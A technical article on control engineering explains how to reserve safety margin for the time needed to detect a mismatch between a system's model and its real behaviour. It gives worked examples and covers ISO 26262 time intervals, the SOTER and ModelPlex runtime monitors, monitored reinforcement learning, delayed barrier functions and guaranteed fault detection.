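# Reserving Safety Margin for the Time Needed to Detect Model Mismatch

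## Why a safety guarantee needs a reserve for detection time

Controllers run cars, aircraft, chemical plants and robots by turning measurements into commands. Where a failure could hurt people, engineers use a mathematical model of the machine to try to prove that its controller is safe. If a motor burns out or the road ices over, the machine may stop behaving as the model describes, and the proof then no longer applies. Some time passes before any test detects the change. A reserve for detection time is a distance from danger that the system keeps during ordinary operation, large enough that it can still recover when the change is detected late.

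The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. At each time step the controller chooses an input u, and the model gives the next state x' as a function of x, u and a disturbance w. The disturbance represents gusts, bumps and changes of load, which the designer cannot predict but can bound. The system must always stay within a set of states called the safe set. A typical proof picks a region inside the safe set and shows that, from any state in that region, the controller's input keeps the next state in the region for every disturbance within the bound. It follows that a system that starts in the region stays there at every later step.

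A safety guarantee proved from a model applies only while the real system behaves as the model allows. A model mismatch begins when the system does something outside the model and its stated disturbances. For example, a valve may stop responding, or a gust may exceed the model's bound on wind. The theorem is still true after that, but its assumptions no longer hold, so it can't be used to predict where the state will go next. The same applies to a learned policy, a controller produced by a training algorithm, if its safety proof uses a model.

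Engineers therefore often pair two controllers. The nominal controller runs the system in normal operation and is designed for the assumed model. The backup controller is simpler and verified, and it takes over after an alarm. Even if the backup works perfectly, it may start too late to save the system.

### Why every test is late

Most tests for mismatch look at the residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured. When a mismatch begins, the residual does not yet show it. For example, an actuator (a motor, valve or brake) that fails while its command is zero behaves like a healthy one until the next nonzero command. When the residual does change, the change is usually small, and an allowed disturbance could have caused it. A test that raises an alarm at that point will sometimes do so while the model is still correct. To avoid these false alarms, a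 test must wait until the mismatch has grown enough that no allowed disturbance could explain the residual.

The detection delay is the time from the start of the mismatch to the alarm, and it consists of sampling and evidence gathering. The response delay d, counted in time steps, is the detection delay plus the time to compute a response and switch to it.

Sampling delays detection because a monitor checks the system only at certain moments, and the only sign of a failed sensor is a message that doesn't arrive. *Maxwait* (2026) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that combines lidar and radar readings. A fault handler that runs when a late lidar message arrives can't help if the lidar has failed and sends nothing. With a timer and a limit on how long it waits for inputs, the brake program can detect a missing message within that limit, even after a total network failure, as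 long as the computer running it still works. The limit can't be zero because messages take time to travel even when nothing is wrong.

A single odd reading is seldom enough to show that the model is wrong, so the monitor gathers evidence over several. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) defines the detection delay as the number of time samples from a fault's occurrence to its detection, and proves an upper bound on it for faults that are guaranteed to show up in the measurements eventually. Identifying which fault has occurred can take even longer, and some backups require that information. Many statistical tests have no such bound because their delay is random, so a reserve for them can be long enough only with a stated probability.

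The computer must then work out a response, such as new control gains or a new path. Studies of this stage sometimes assume the results of the earlier stages. *Innovative Gain Reconfiguration for Active Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (2024) assumes a hypothetical diagnosis module that reports a jammed actuator 0.1 seconds after the jam. The flight controller then retunes its gains at every time step. Any stability the method achieves depends on that 0.1-second delay.

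Switching can take the longest. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes a method that clears software faults by restarting the whole computer, and the physical machine keeps moving during the restart.

### The reserve condition

The reachable set after k steps contains every state the system could be in k steps after the mismatch began, under any allowed disturbance and any mismatch the designer considers. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system in the safe set indefinitely, and it is often smaller than the safe set. For example, a car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h from one metre away has not yet crashed, but its brakes cannot stop it in time.

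The reserve condition reads as follows. From every state allowed in normal operation, under every mismatch considered and with the nominal controller still acting, the reachable set stays in the safe set for d steps and ends in the recoverable set. With N for the normal operating range, S for the safe set and R for the recoverable set:

Reach_k(N) ⊆ S for k = 0, 1, …, d, and Reach_d(N) ⊆ R.

The condition has to hold from every state in N because a mismatch can begin in any of them. The condition includes the nominal controller because that controller keeps running until the mismatch is detected. Its commands assume the machine hasn't changed, so they can push the state towards danger faster than no commands at all. The part of S outside N is the margin. Designers usually create it by constraint tightening, which means planning against limits stricter than the real ones.

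While the model is correct, the nominal controller must also be able to keep the state inside N despite disturbances. Longer detection delays shrink N, and if the delay is long enough, N becomes too small for any controller to keep the state inside it.

The restart design contains a published form of this condition. In every control cycle, a decision module checks that the state will stay in the safety region through the coming cycle and a possible restart, and that it will end in the region from which the simple base controller can keep it safe. If the check fails, the module uses the base controller's command. In this design, the delay d is one control cycle plus the restart time. The design also uses the base controller in the first cycle after any restart, because the module then lacks the previous command that its check needs.

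Other results give guarantees that begin only when the system detects the change. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) defines a recoverable set as the states that the controller can steer into a safe configuration within a given number of steps. Its recovery lemma assumes that the state is already in that set at detection. The purpose of the margin is to make that assumption true, however long detection takes.

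### A lost input, worked through

The system x' = 1.2x + u + w has a single state, a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.05 and the safe set |x| ≤ 1. Without control, x grows by a fifth at every step, much as a balancing robot's lean grows. The nominal controller u = −1.2x cancels this growth, so the next state equals w, and x stays within 0.05 of zero in normal operation. No controller can hold x in a narrower range, because it has to choose u before the disturbance arrives.

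The mismatch is that, from some step on, the input u has no effect and the system follows x' = 1.2x + w. A backup actuator can still apply an input of magnitude up to 0.3. At the edge of the safe set, x = 1, with the disturbance pushing outward, the backup brings the state to 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.95. It can therefore keep the state safe from any starting point in the safe set, so here the recoverable set and the safe set are the same.

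During the delay nothing opposes the growth. In the worst case |x| becomes 1.2|x| + 0.05 after one step and 1.44|x| + 0.05(1 + 1.2) after two. Summing the series for d steps gives

1.2^d · |x| + 0.25 · (1.2^d − 1).

This bound rises at every step, so only the last step needs checking. Setting it to at most 1 and solving for the starting state gives the allowed operating range:

|x| ≤ 1.25 / 1.2^d − 0.25.

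The table lists this range, and beside it the range for a weaker backup that can push only with |u| ≤ 0.2.

| Delay d (steps) | Growth factor 1.2^d | Allowed range, backup 0.3 | Allowed range, backup 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
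| 8 | 4.30 | 0.04 | none |

With the stronger backup, a delay of three steps removes more than half of the safe set, and a delay of five steps removes three quarters. The nominal controller can still hold the range of 0.10 that remains at seven steps, but at eight steps the range is 0.04, less than the 0.05 that normal control needs. The longest tolerable delay is therefore seven steps, whatever margin is chosen.

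The limit on detection delay depends on both growth and disturbance. Without disturbance, the nominal controller could hold the state at exactly zero, where a lost input does no harm, and the delay would have no limit. Halving the disturbance bound to 0.025 raises the limit from seven steps to eleven. With the original bound, the limit would be ten steps if the state grew by 10 per cent per step instead of 20, and nineteen if it did not grow. In some systems, the state grows faster than any controller can learn the new dynamics, and no margin is large enough.

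The weaker backup shows why the end of the delay needs its own requirement. With |u| ≤ 0.2, the backup can hold the state only up to 0.75, because above that growth and disturbance together can exceed its largest correction. The state must therefore stay below 1 during the delay and be below 0.75 when the delay ends. The allowed range shrinks to 1/1.2^d − 0.25, and the delay limit falls to six steps. With |u| ≤ 0.1, the recoverable set ends at 0.25 and the limit is two steps.

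Which mismatches the designer plans for matters just as much. Suppose the actuator jams at its last command instead of going dead, and the backup disconnects it on taking over. The last command can be as large as 0.06 in normal operation, and until the switch it adds a steady push to the disturbance. A state that starts at 0.05 can then reach 0.94 after five steps and 1.24 after six. A designer who sized the reserve for a dead actuator and allowed seven steps before the switch could therefore lose control of the system if the actuator jammed.

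In the same example, suppose the input fails when x = 0.05 and the controller commands −0.06. The healthy model predicts a next state between −0.05 and 0.05, while the broken system produces one between 0.01 and 0.11. Any reading from 0.01 to 0.05 fits both. A test that never raises a false alarm therefore cannot guarantee an alarm on the first reading, and if the disturbance keeps cancelling the growth, it may never raise one.

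With perfect measurements, that silence is less of a concern because the state stays within 0.05 of zero while the test is silent. At the first reading beyond that range, the state is at most 0.11, which leaves six steps for computing and switching. The seven-step limit applies to delays that continue regardless of the state, such as a fixed diagnosis time or a restart.

### The deadline in continuous time

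Real machines move between samples, and a formula in continuous time gives the deadline directly. Gallehdari, Meskin and Khorasani (2015), in *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, derive one for a team of vehicles that follow a leader. Each vehicle tracks a fault-free virtual copy of itself, with state r(t) and input v(t). An actuator fault occurs at time T, and the old control law keeps running until a reconfigured one replaces it at T + Δ. In between, the deviation e = x − r obeys

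de/dt = F·e + (B^f − B)·v, with F = A + c₁·B^f·K.

Here A describes how the vehicle moves by itself, B and B^f describe what the actuators do before and after the fault, and c₁K is the feedback gain of the old controller. Let x_max be the largest state that the mission tolerates, for instance a maximum speed or diving depth. The longest permissible delay Δ solves

x_max = r(T + Δ) + exp(F·Δ)·(x(T) − r(T)) + ∫ exp(F·(T + Δ − s))·(B^f − B)·v(s) ds,

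where the integral runs from T to T + Δ. The right-hand side adds the planned motion of the copy, the growth of any deviation that existed when the fault struck, and the accumulated effect of commands that the damaged actuators fail to carry out. (The integral as printed lacks the factor B^f − B, although the differential equation it solves contains it.) If F has no growing mode, the state may never reach x_max and there may be no deadline at all. If it has one, the state grows exponentially and every second of delay costs more than the one before.

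For the lost input the formula becomes very short. Let the virtual copy rest at zero, so that r and v vanish, and let the growth rate be a = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182 per step, which matches a factor of 1.2. Then Δ = ln(x_max / x(T)) / a. For x_max = 1 and a state of 0.05 at the moment of the fault, this gives 16.4 steps, more than twice the limit found above. The difference is the disturbance, which the formula leaves out. Adding a constant outward push that matches the bound of 0.05 per step changes the result to

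Δ = (1/a) · ln((x_max + 0.25) / (x(T) + 0.25)) ≈ 7.8 steps,

and rounding down to whole steps recovers the limit of seven.

The formula also leaves out the recoverable set. The linear model that Gallehdari and colleagues use does not limit actuator strength, so the reconfigured controller can correct any finite deviation and the deadline comes only from x_max. A backup with limited strength needs a smaller value than x_max, as when 0.75 replaced 1 for the weaker backup.

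The simulation uses five Sentry vehicles, autonomous submarines that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution built for deep surveys. At 25 seconds, one vehicle loses a thruster completely. At the same moment, another loses 30 per cent of one thruster, and a second thruster on it sticks at a fixed value. If the controllers are not reconfigured, the vehicles' states grow without bound. If new control laws take over at 30 seconds, the states diverge for the five seconds in between and then return to the leader's. The simulation shows recovery after one delay and one set of faults, but a reserve has to cover the worst delay and the worst faults.

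### The time intervals of ISO 26262

Car makers do this calculation using other terms. They come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, whose first part defines them (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018; since marked for revision). The fault tolerant time interval is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection. The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the vehicle reaches a safe state or enters emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps it safe in the meantime. Detection and reaction together make up the fault handling time interval, which must be less than the fault tolerant time interval, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains.

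In the lost-input example, the fault tolerant time interval is eight steps. From 0.05, the worst disturbance carries the state to 0.82 after seven steps and to 1.04 after eight, so handling has to take fewer than eight. This agrees with the reserve condition because the stronger backup can hold the entire safe set. With the backup limited to 0.2, the interval is still eight steps, but the state can be at 0.82 when the system switches at step seven, and the backup can't guarantee recovery from there. The standard's rule covers this case, since the reaction interval ends only when the system is safe, and from 0.82 it may never end. But an engineer who had measured the reaction time from milder starting states could wrongly conclude that detection and reaction fit within the fault tolerant time interval.

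Detection can also take longer than the time between two tests. Safety mechanisms often react only after several errors in a row, so that a passing glitch does not trigger them. If a test runs every 10 milliseconds and has to fail three times, a fault that begins just after one test goes unreported for about 30 milliseconds. Latency also grows when a function depends on many components. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* describes how a central computer reduces this latency but becomes a single point of failure.

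*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) assigns a fault tolerant time interval to each of its safety goals, which include avoiding a collision in nominal and in fall-back operation. Arbitration logic selects between the two modes, and every possible switch-over sequence has to finish within the interval.

Reserving time for detection depends on knowing how long the fault tolerant time interval is, and the methods for determining it are weaker than the definitions suggest. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, add that test engineers can record the moment of a fault exactly but judge the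 onset of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed, acceleration and surroundings, with a threshold that marks the onset. Engineers then inject faults in test vehicles and simulations, time how long the score takes to cross the threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. The result depends on the catalogue of driving situations they use. A failed brake may endanger nobody until the driver needs it, so if the catalogue omits the situation where that need comes soonest, the interval will be too long.

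## Monitors that check once per control cycle: SOTER and ModelPlex

The response delay is easiest to plan for when the monitor runs at fixed intervals. If it checks a machine every 150 milliseconds, a problem that shows in the measurements can go unnoticed for at most 150 milliseconds. The designer can calculate in advance how far the machine might move in that time. SOTER and ModelPlex both rely on this calculation. SOTER predicts where the state could go with a model of the machine that is assumed to be correct. ModelPlex also checks whether the machine still behaves as its model allows.

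### The 2Δ rule

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a framework for programming robots that run unverified software. It follows the older Simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller, a safe controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The advanced controller serves as the nominal controller. It performs well but may be unsafe, for instance because it is a neural network or a vendor's closed software. The safe controller serves as the backup. It is verified but slower, and if it were always in charge, the robot would do its job slowly or not at all. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

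In SOTER, each part runs periodically. In a sample program for a drone, the advanced controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the safe controller every 60 and the decision module every 150. The safe controller's period must be no longer than the decision module's period, Δ.

Suppose the decision module checked only Δ ahead. If the state will stay in the safe set for at least Δ, the module leaves the advanced controller in control. By the next check, the state may be at the edge of the safe set. The module then switches to the safe controller, but if that controller ran just before the switch, its next run may be almost Δ away. Until then, the advanced controller's last command still acts and can push the state out of the safe set.

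The decision module closes this gap by looking ahead 2Δ. It hands control to the safe controller whenever some sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. If a state passes this check, the system still has at least Δ of safe time left at the next check, and the safe controller runs at least once in that time.

This is the reserve condition with a delay of 2Δ, because up to Δ can pass before the next check and up to another Δ before the safe controller runs. The recoverable set equals the safe set because SOTER requires a safe controller that can keep the system in the safe set from any state in it. The calculation is more cautious than the reserve condition in that it allows for every command the actuators accept, not just those the nominal controller would issue. The designer therefore needs to know the range of possible commands but nothing about the advanced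 controller's code.

The safety theorem has these conditions:

- The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often.
- Both controllers send their commands to the same outputs.
- From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the system in the safe set for good.
- Control returns to the advanced controller only in a smaller return set, from which no command can take the state out of the safe set within 2Δ.

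If these conditions hold and the system starts inside the safe set with the safe controller in charge, the state never leaves the safe set. The proof shows that, at every moment, either the safe controller is in charge and the state is in the safe set, or the advanced controller is in charge and no command could take the state out of that set within Δ. A further condition requires the safe controller to eventually bring the system into the return set and keep it there for at least Δ. Safety does not depend on this condition, but without it the advanced controller might never regain control.

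### The cost of a longer period

The reserve grows with Δ. For example, a drone flying straight at a wall at 4 metres per second, able to speed up or brake at 4 metres per second squared, needs 2 metres to stop. The safe set therefore cannot include any state in which the drone has this speed and is less than 2 metres from the wall. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates the drone towards the wall for the whole 2Δ, so the drone covers more ground before braking and needs more room to stop from its higher speed. For speed v and acceleration a, these two effects together add 4vΔ + 4aΔ² to the stopping distance.

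| Checking period Δ (s) | Extra distance for the delay (m) | Distance at which the safe controller takes over (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 2.84 |
| 0.15 | 2.76 | 4.76 |
| 0.30 | 6.24 | 8.24 |
| 0.60 | 15.36 | 17.36 |

The safe controller thus takes over farther from the wall as Δ grows, and in a tight space it may never give control back. If the drone flies between two walls 10 metres apart, the best state for handing control to the advanced controller is a hover in the middle, 5 metres from each wall. With Δ at 0.6 seconds, the worst command could carry the drone 5.76 metres before it stopped, so even this state fails the check. No state between the walls passes once Δ exceeds about 0.56 seconds.

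Desai and colleagues saw the same effect when they computed the switching boundaries for their drone's surroundings. A large Δ moves the boundaries away from the obstacles and leaves much of the workspace to the safe controller. With a very small Δ, the return set begins close to the switching boundary, so the system may switch back and forth between the controllers. SOTER leaves the choice of Δ to the programmer.

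The rule also reserves more margin than necessary when the safe controller runs faster than the decision module. In the sample program, the safe controller acts within 60 milliseconds of a switch, so a look-ahead of 210 milliseconds would be enough instead of 300. For the drone at 4 metres per second, this would cut the extra distance from 2.76 to 1.86 metres.

The drone also has a decision module for its battery. It hands control to a planner that lands the drone when

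current charge − largest possible drain in 2Δ < charge needed to land.

If landing takes 10 per cent of the charge and the worst commands drain 0.5 per cent per second, the landing starts below 12 per cent with a Δ of 2 seconds and below 30 per cent with a Δ of 20 seconds. A drone's charge changes more slowly than its position, so Desai and colleagues could use a longer period for battery safety than for collision avoidance.

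The battery module departs from the theorem because its safe controller can't keep the drone within the declared safe set from every state in that set. The set includes any charge above zero, but a drone high in the air with 1 per cent left cannot land. The switching rule avoids this problem by comparing the charge with the amount needed to land, which is the boundary of the recoverable set. If the designers had applied the general rule to the declared safe set, the drone could have run out of power on its way down.

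### Drones with SOTER

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a 3DR Iris, a small quadrotor, in the air and in simulation. Its standard autopilot flies fast between waypoints but overshoots in sharp manoeuvres, sometimes into an obstacle. On a course of four waypoints, the autopilot alone took 10 seconds on average but could collide, while the safe controller alone took 24 seconds. With SOTER switching between the two, the drone took 14 seconds.

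In a longer test, a simulated drone flew for 104 hours and covered about 1,505 kilometres between random points. On 109 occasions, safe controllers took over and avoided a possible failure. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it in time. The theorem requires the safe controller to run at least once every Δ. The operating-system timers in the test did not enforce this, and the delay exceeded the bound that the 2Δ rule relies on. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work.

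A designer who knows that a switch will take longer can include that time in the model. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2021) does this for a water heater that turns on or off two time units after the command, and tightens the switching conditions to keep the temperature within its limits.

SOTER's other assumptions concern the world outside the computer. It assumes that state estimates are accurate within known bounds. The drone study also assumes that all obstacles stand still at known positions and that there is no wind. The decision module relies on these assumptions when it checks the state, but it does not check whether they hold.

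Suppose the drone in the example above has lost half its braking power without anyone knowing. With Δ at 0.15 seconds, it just passes the check at 4.76 metres from the wall. The advanced controller accelerates for 0.3 seconds, and the safe controller then takes over as planned, with 3.38 metres left and a speed of 5.2 metres per second. That is just enough distance to stop with full brakes, but with half the braking power the drone needs 6.76 metres, so it hits the wall at 3.7 metres per second. SOTER's reserve covers a bad controller for 2Δ, but it doesn't account for changes in the drone itself.

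Musau and colleagues' decision module for a tenth-scale racing car also depends on a model of the car's surroundings, in which an opposing car keeps the same speed and direction throughout the look-ahead.

### ModelPlex and its three monitors

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives, from a safety proof, the tests that the real system must pass for the proof to apply. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems in which a computer acts at intervals while the physics runs continuously. A theorem prover does the heavy computation in advance and produces a formula in ordinary arithmetic, so the monitor only has to evaluate that formula on measured values while the system runs.

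Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The level x changes at the rate of the flow f, which the controller sets between −1 and 1 litre per second. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds, and the tank holds m litres. The proof allows the controller any flow that cannot fill the tank before its next run:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

With 9 litres in a 10-litre tank and two seconds between runs, the flow may be at most 0.5 litres per second. This limit already includes a margin for the time between runs, assuming the tank behaves exactly as modelled.

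The controller monitor compares each command with this limit. If the installed, unverified controller commands 0.8 litres per second, the monitor replaces that command with one that the proof covers. ModelPlex can replace a single command in this way, whereas the Simplex architecture switches to another controller.

The model monitor tests the physics. At each check it takes the previous level, the new level, the flow and the elapsed time t, and tests whether the model could have produced the change. For the tank, the main condition is

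new level = previous level + f·t,

along with the limits on the flow and on t. The difference between the two sides is a residual. Real water doesn't follow the equation exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer allow some slack around the expected level.

The model monitor's check can fail while the level is still safe, whereas a simpler test of whether the level is below 10 litres would fail only after the tank had overflowed. But the model monitor can still detect a mismatch too late. Suppose a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.4 litres per second just after the controller has chosen a flow of 0.5. The monitor detects the mismatch at its next check, two seconds later, but by then the level is 10.8 litres and the tank has overflowed.

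The prediction monitor exists for this case. The designer states a largest deviation between the real system and the model, and the monitor asks before each command takes effect whether any deviation up to that size could make the system unsafe before the next check. If the tank's inflow may be off by up to δ, the command passes only if

x + (f + δ)·ε ≤ m.

This is constraint tightening, with a reserve of δε litres. For δ = 0.4 and two seconds between checks, the reserve is 0.8 litres, and the largest allowed flow at 9 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.1 litres per second. If the valve fails under this tighter limit, the level reaches exactly 10 litres at the next check, when the model monitor raises the alarm and a fail-safe action takes over. The tank is then full but has not overflowed.

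The recovery depends on the same bound. An open drain removes 1 litre per second and the broken valve adds 0.4, so the level falls. If the valve could add more than 1 litre per second, the level in a full tank would rise whatever the controller did. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far the real system can depart from its model. If the designer has no such limit, the monitors still detect deviations when measurements are taken, and the fail-safe action reduces the danger as early as possible.

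The bound also covers mismatches that the model monitor never reports. If the slack is 0.1 litres, a leak of 0.04 litres per second into the tank raises no alarm, because it adds only 0.08 litres in two seconds. The leak is harmless because the controller measures the level again at each run, and the reserve of 0.8 litres is much larger than what the leak can add between runs. An unreported mismatch would be dangerous only if the slack were larger than the reserve.

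The clock limits only part of the detection delay, because a valve that jams shut at zero flow goes undetected until the controller commands a different flow. The prediction monitor also covers this period, provided that the jammed valve never deviates from the model by more than δ between two checks.

ModelPlex looks ahead by one period and SOTER by two. ModelPlex's prediction monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators and can replace it. SOTER's decision module checks only the state, so it must allow for the worst possible command and then for the wait until the safe controller runs. For the drone at 4 metres per second with a period of 0.15 seconds, a command to hold speed requires only 0.6 metres of extra distance under ModelPlex if the model is exact, compared with 2.76 metres under SOTER's rule. However, ModelPlex's monitor must sit between the controller and the actuators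 and finish its calculation before each command goes out.

A proof about a model does not rule out errors in the program that runs on the machine, such as rounding errors or coding mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this by generating verified executable programs from verified models, and they tested the result on commercial robot hardware. The proof then depends on the physical environment behaving as modelled, so they also generate monitors that test this at each check.

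### What remains proved when a learning agent leaves its model

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. An untrained agent tries dangerous actions, and a trained one may still choose them. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises a 2018 method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that puts ModelPlex monitors around such agents. The safety proof supplies a condition under which each action, such as accelerating or braking, is safe. The controller monitor removes any action whose condition fails, and the agent learns among the rest. Meanwhile, a model monitor checks that the environment follows the model.

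Designers can add the monitors only after training, to filter the finished agent's actions, or use them throughout training. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the early feedback from monitoring during training speeds up learning considerably. The learned policy can also be provably safe if training starts from a safe policy.

These guarantees end when the model monitor's check fails. For example, the condition for safe braking relies on the model's braking distance, so on ice it permits the agent to brake too late. The 2018 method then uses the monitors to measure how far the system has left the verified region and includes that distance in the reward. The agent therefore tends to move back towards safety, but there is no proof that it will get there. Unlike the prediction monitor, the controller and model monitors also reserve no safety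 margin, so the state may already be unsafe when they raise an alarm.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that earlier methods, including their own, offer no formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail. They instead start with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. When a monitor detects that a model does not match what happened, the algorithm removes that model, which gives the agent more actions to choose from. In one version, the agent chooses actions to help rule out models.

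If one of the models is correct, identifying it slowly does not endanger the system, because the agent's actions are already safe under that model. The delay only keeps the agent more cautious than it needs to be. This is a different kind of reserve, in which the agent gives up some actions until it has enough evidence to identify the correct model. There must always be an action that is safe under all the remaining models, and this requirement is harder to satisfy the more the models differ.

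The method helps less when the system changes partway through a run. In the tank example, suppose one candidate model has a sound valve and the other has a valve that leaks 0.4 litres per second. At 9 litres the agent must choose a flow of at most 0.1, because the leak may be real. Two seconds later the level is 9.2 litres, which agrees with the sound valve, so the algorithm removes the leaking model. The agent may now choose a flow of 0.4, and if the valve breaks at that moment, the level reaches 10.8 litres by the next check. The method protected the tank against a valve that was broken from the start, but not against one that broke after the leaking model was removed. To protect against both, a designer would need a model in which the valve can break at any time, and the agent would have to keep to the lower flow permanently.

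### Barrier functions when commands arrive late

Many recent safety filters use control barrier functions. A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter changes the nominal controller's command as little as possible while keeping h from falling faster than a set limit. This limit shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set, so the state can approach the edge but not cross it. The filter runs continuously or at every step and needs no separate switch to a backup.

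The argument fails if commands take effect late, because the filter checks the current state but the command acts on a later one. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) studies a known delay τ between sending a command and its effect. The filter cannot change the commands already sent for the next τ seconds. The method therefore runs the model forward from the current state through those commands and applies the barrier condition to the predicted state at time t + τ. The safety theorem also assumes that the commands sent before the filter began keep the system safe for the first τ seconds, since starting in a safe state does not guarantee this.

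In their simulation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second follows a slower one at 14, with a gap of 105 metres and a delay of 1.2 seconds. At these speeds, the gap shrinks by 7.2 metres before a new command takes effect. A filter that ignores the delay brakes too late, and the car violates the limits on both distance and braking force. With the prediction, the car stays within both limits. If the filter assumes a delay of 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2, the car again violates the distance limit. Kiss and colleagues correct this with an extra term that makes the filter more cautious near the edge of the safe set. If the effect of the prediction error stays below a bound set by this term, the state remains in the safe set. With larger errors, the state remains only in an enlarged set around the safe set.

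While the model is right, the prediction compensates for most of the effect of a known delay because the filter can brake early. After a model mismatch, the commands already sent but not yet in effect were safe only under the old model, and the filter's prediction for new commands is also wrong. A command sent in response to an alarm takes effect at least τ seconds after the alarm, so the response delay includes τ and the system needs a margin for it.

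Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, measure how delay reduces the disturbance that a filter can tolerate. They compare a filter on the robot, which uses fresh measurements, with barrier conditions in a remote planner that receives measurements over a slow network and predicts the present state from old ones. Let M be the largest error in the predicted next state that the barrier condition can absorb. The local filter tolerates disturbances up to M. For the first step of its plan, the remote planner tolerates only

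M/G − d, with G = S_{τ+1} + (1 − γ)·S_τ and S_r = 1 + L + L² + … + L^{r−1}.

Here τ is the known delay in steps, L is the largest factor by which an error can grow in one step, and γ is the fraction by which h may fall in one step. d accounts for any further delay unknown to the planner. Each step of delay adds another term to the sums, because an old disturbance has had longer to grow. With L = 1.2, the growth factor of the lost-input example, and γ = 0.5, a delay of three steps leaves the planner about 14 per cent of the local filter's tolerance, and six steps leave less than 6 per cent. Later steps of the plan tolerate even less for the same M.

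Beger and colleagues simulated a three-joint robot arm that had to reach two points without touching two obstacles. They ran each design 50 times at each delay, with steps of 50 milliseconds. The controllers used a simplified model of the arm, which created a mild mismatch, and the simulation also included random disturbances. The table gives the number of unsafe runs.

| Delay (steps) | Local filter | Remote planner | Both combined |
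|---|---|---|---|
| 3 known | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 known, up to 1 unknown | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 known | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 known, up to 1 unknown | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The local filter was almost as safe at long delays as at short ones, but it reacted late. It typically let the arm come within 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres of the edge of the safe set, compared with 1 to 5 millimetres for the remote planner, and its corrections changed the arm's torque much more abruptly. In the combined design, the remote planner steers around obstacles early and the local filter corrects the planner's errors.

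The full combined design also reserves some actuator strength by planning with tighter command limits, which leaves the local filter force for its corrections. Beger and colleagues leave the size of this reserve to future work, and they ran their simulations without the tightened barrier conditions that their guarantees require. The combined design's perfect record has therefore been shown only for these 200 runs with this small mismatch.

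## Faults that must reveal themselves within a known number of steps

A monitor that runs on a fixed schedule may need many measurements to recognise a fault. ModelPlex deals with this by limiting how far the machine may depart from its model between two checks. Another approach is to calculate in advance the maximum number of measurements needed to detect a particular fault. Farshad Harirchi, Sze Zheng Yong and Necmiye Ozay do this in *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, for machines that switch between a few modes of operation. Their bound can serve as the detection delay in the reserve condition.

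### When two models cannot produce the same data

In each mode of a switched affine model, the next state is a linear function of the state and input plus a constant. A cooling system, for example, has one mode with the chiller on and one with it off. In mode i,

x' = A_i·x + B_i·u + f_i + ν and y = C_i·x + D_i·u + g_i + η,

where y is the list of sensor readings, ν the disturbance and η the measurement error. The designer sets bounds on the states, the inputs, the disturbance and the error. The monitor records only u and y and doesn't need to know which mode is active. A fault is a second model of the same kind, such as the same cooling system with its pump at half speed.

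A recording of length T consists of T successive inputs and sensor readings. Two models are T-distinguishable if no recording of length T fits both. With B_T(G) for all the recordings that the healthy model G can produce, and B_T(F) for those of the fault model F, the condition is

B_T(G) ∩ B_T(F) = ∅.

The guarantee covers every starting state, mode sequence, input and noise value within the bounds. It fails if both models could produce the same recording, however unlikely that recording is.

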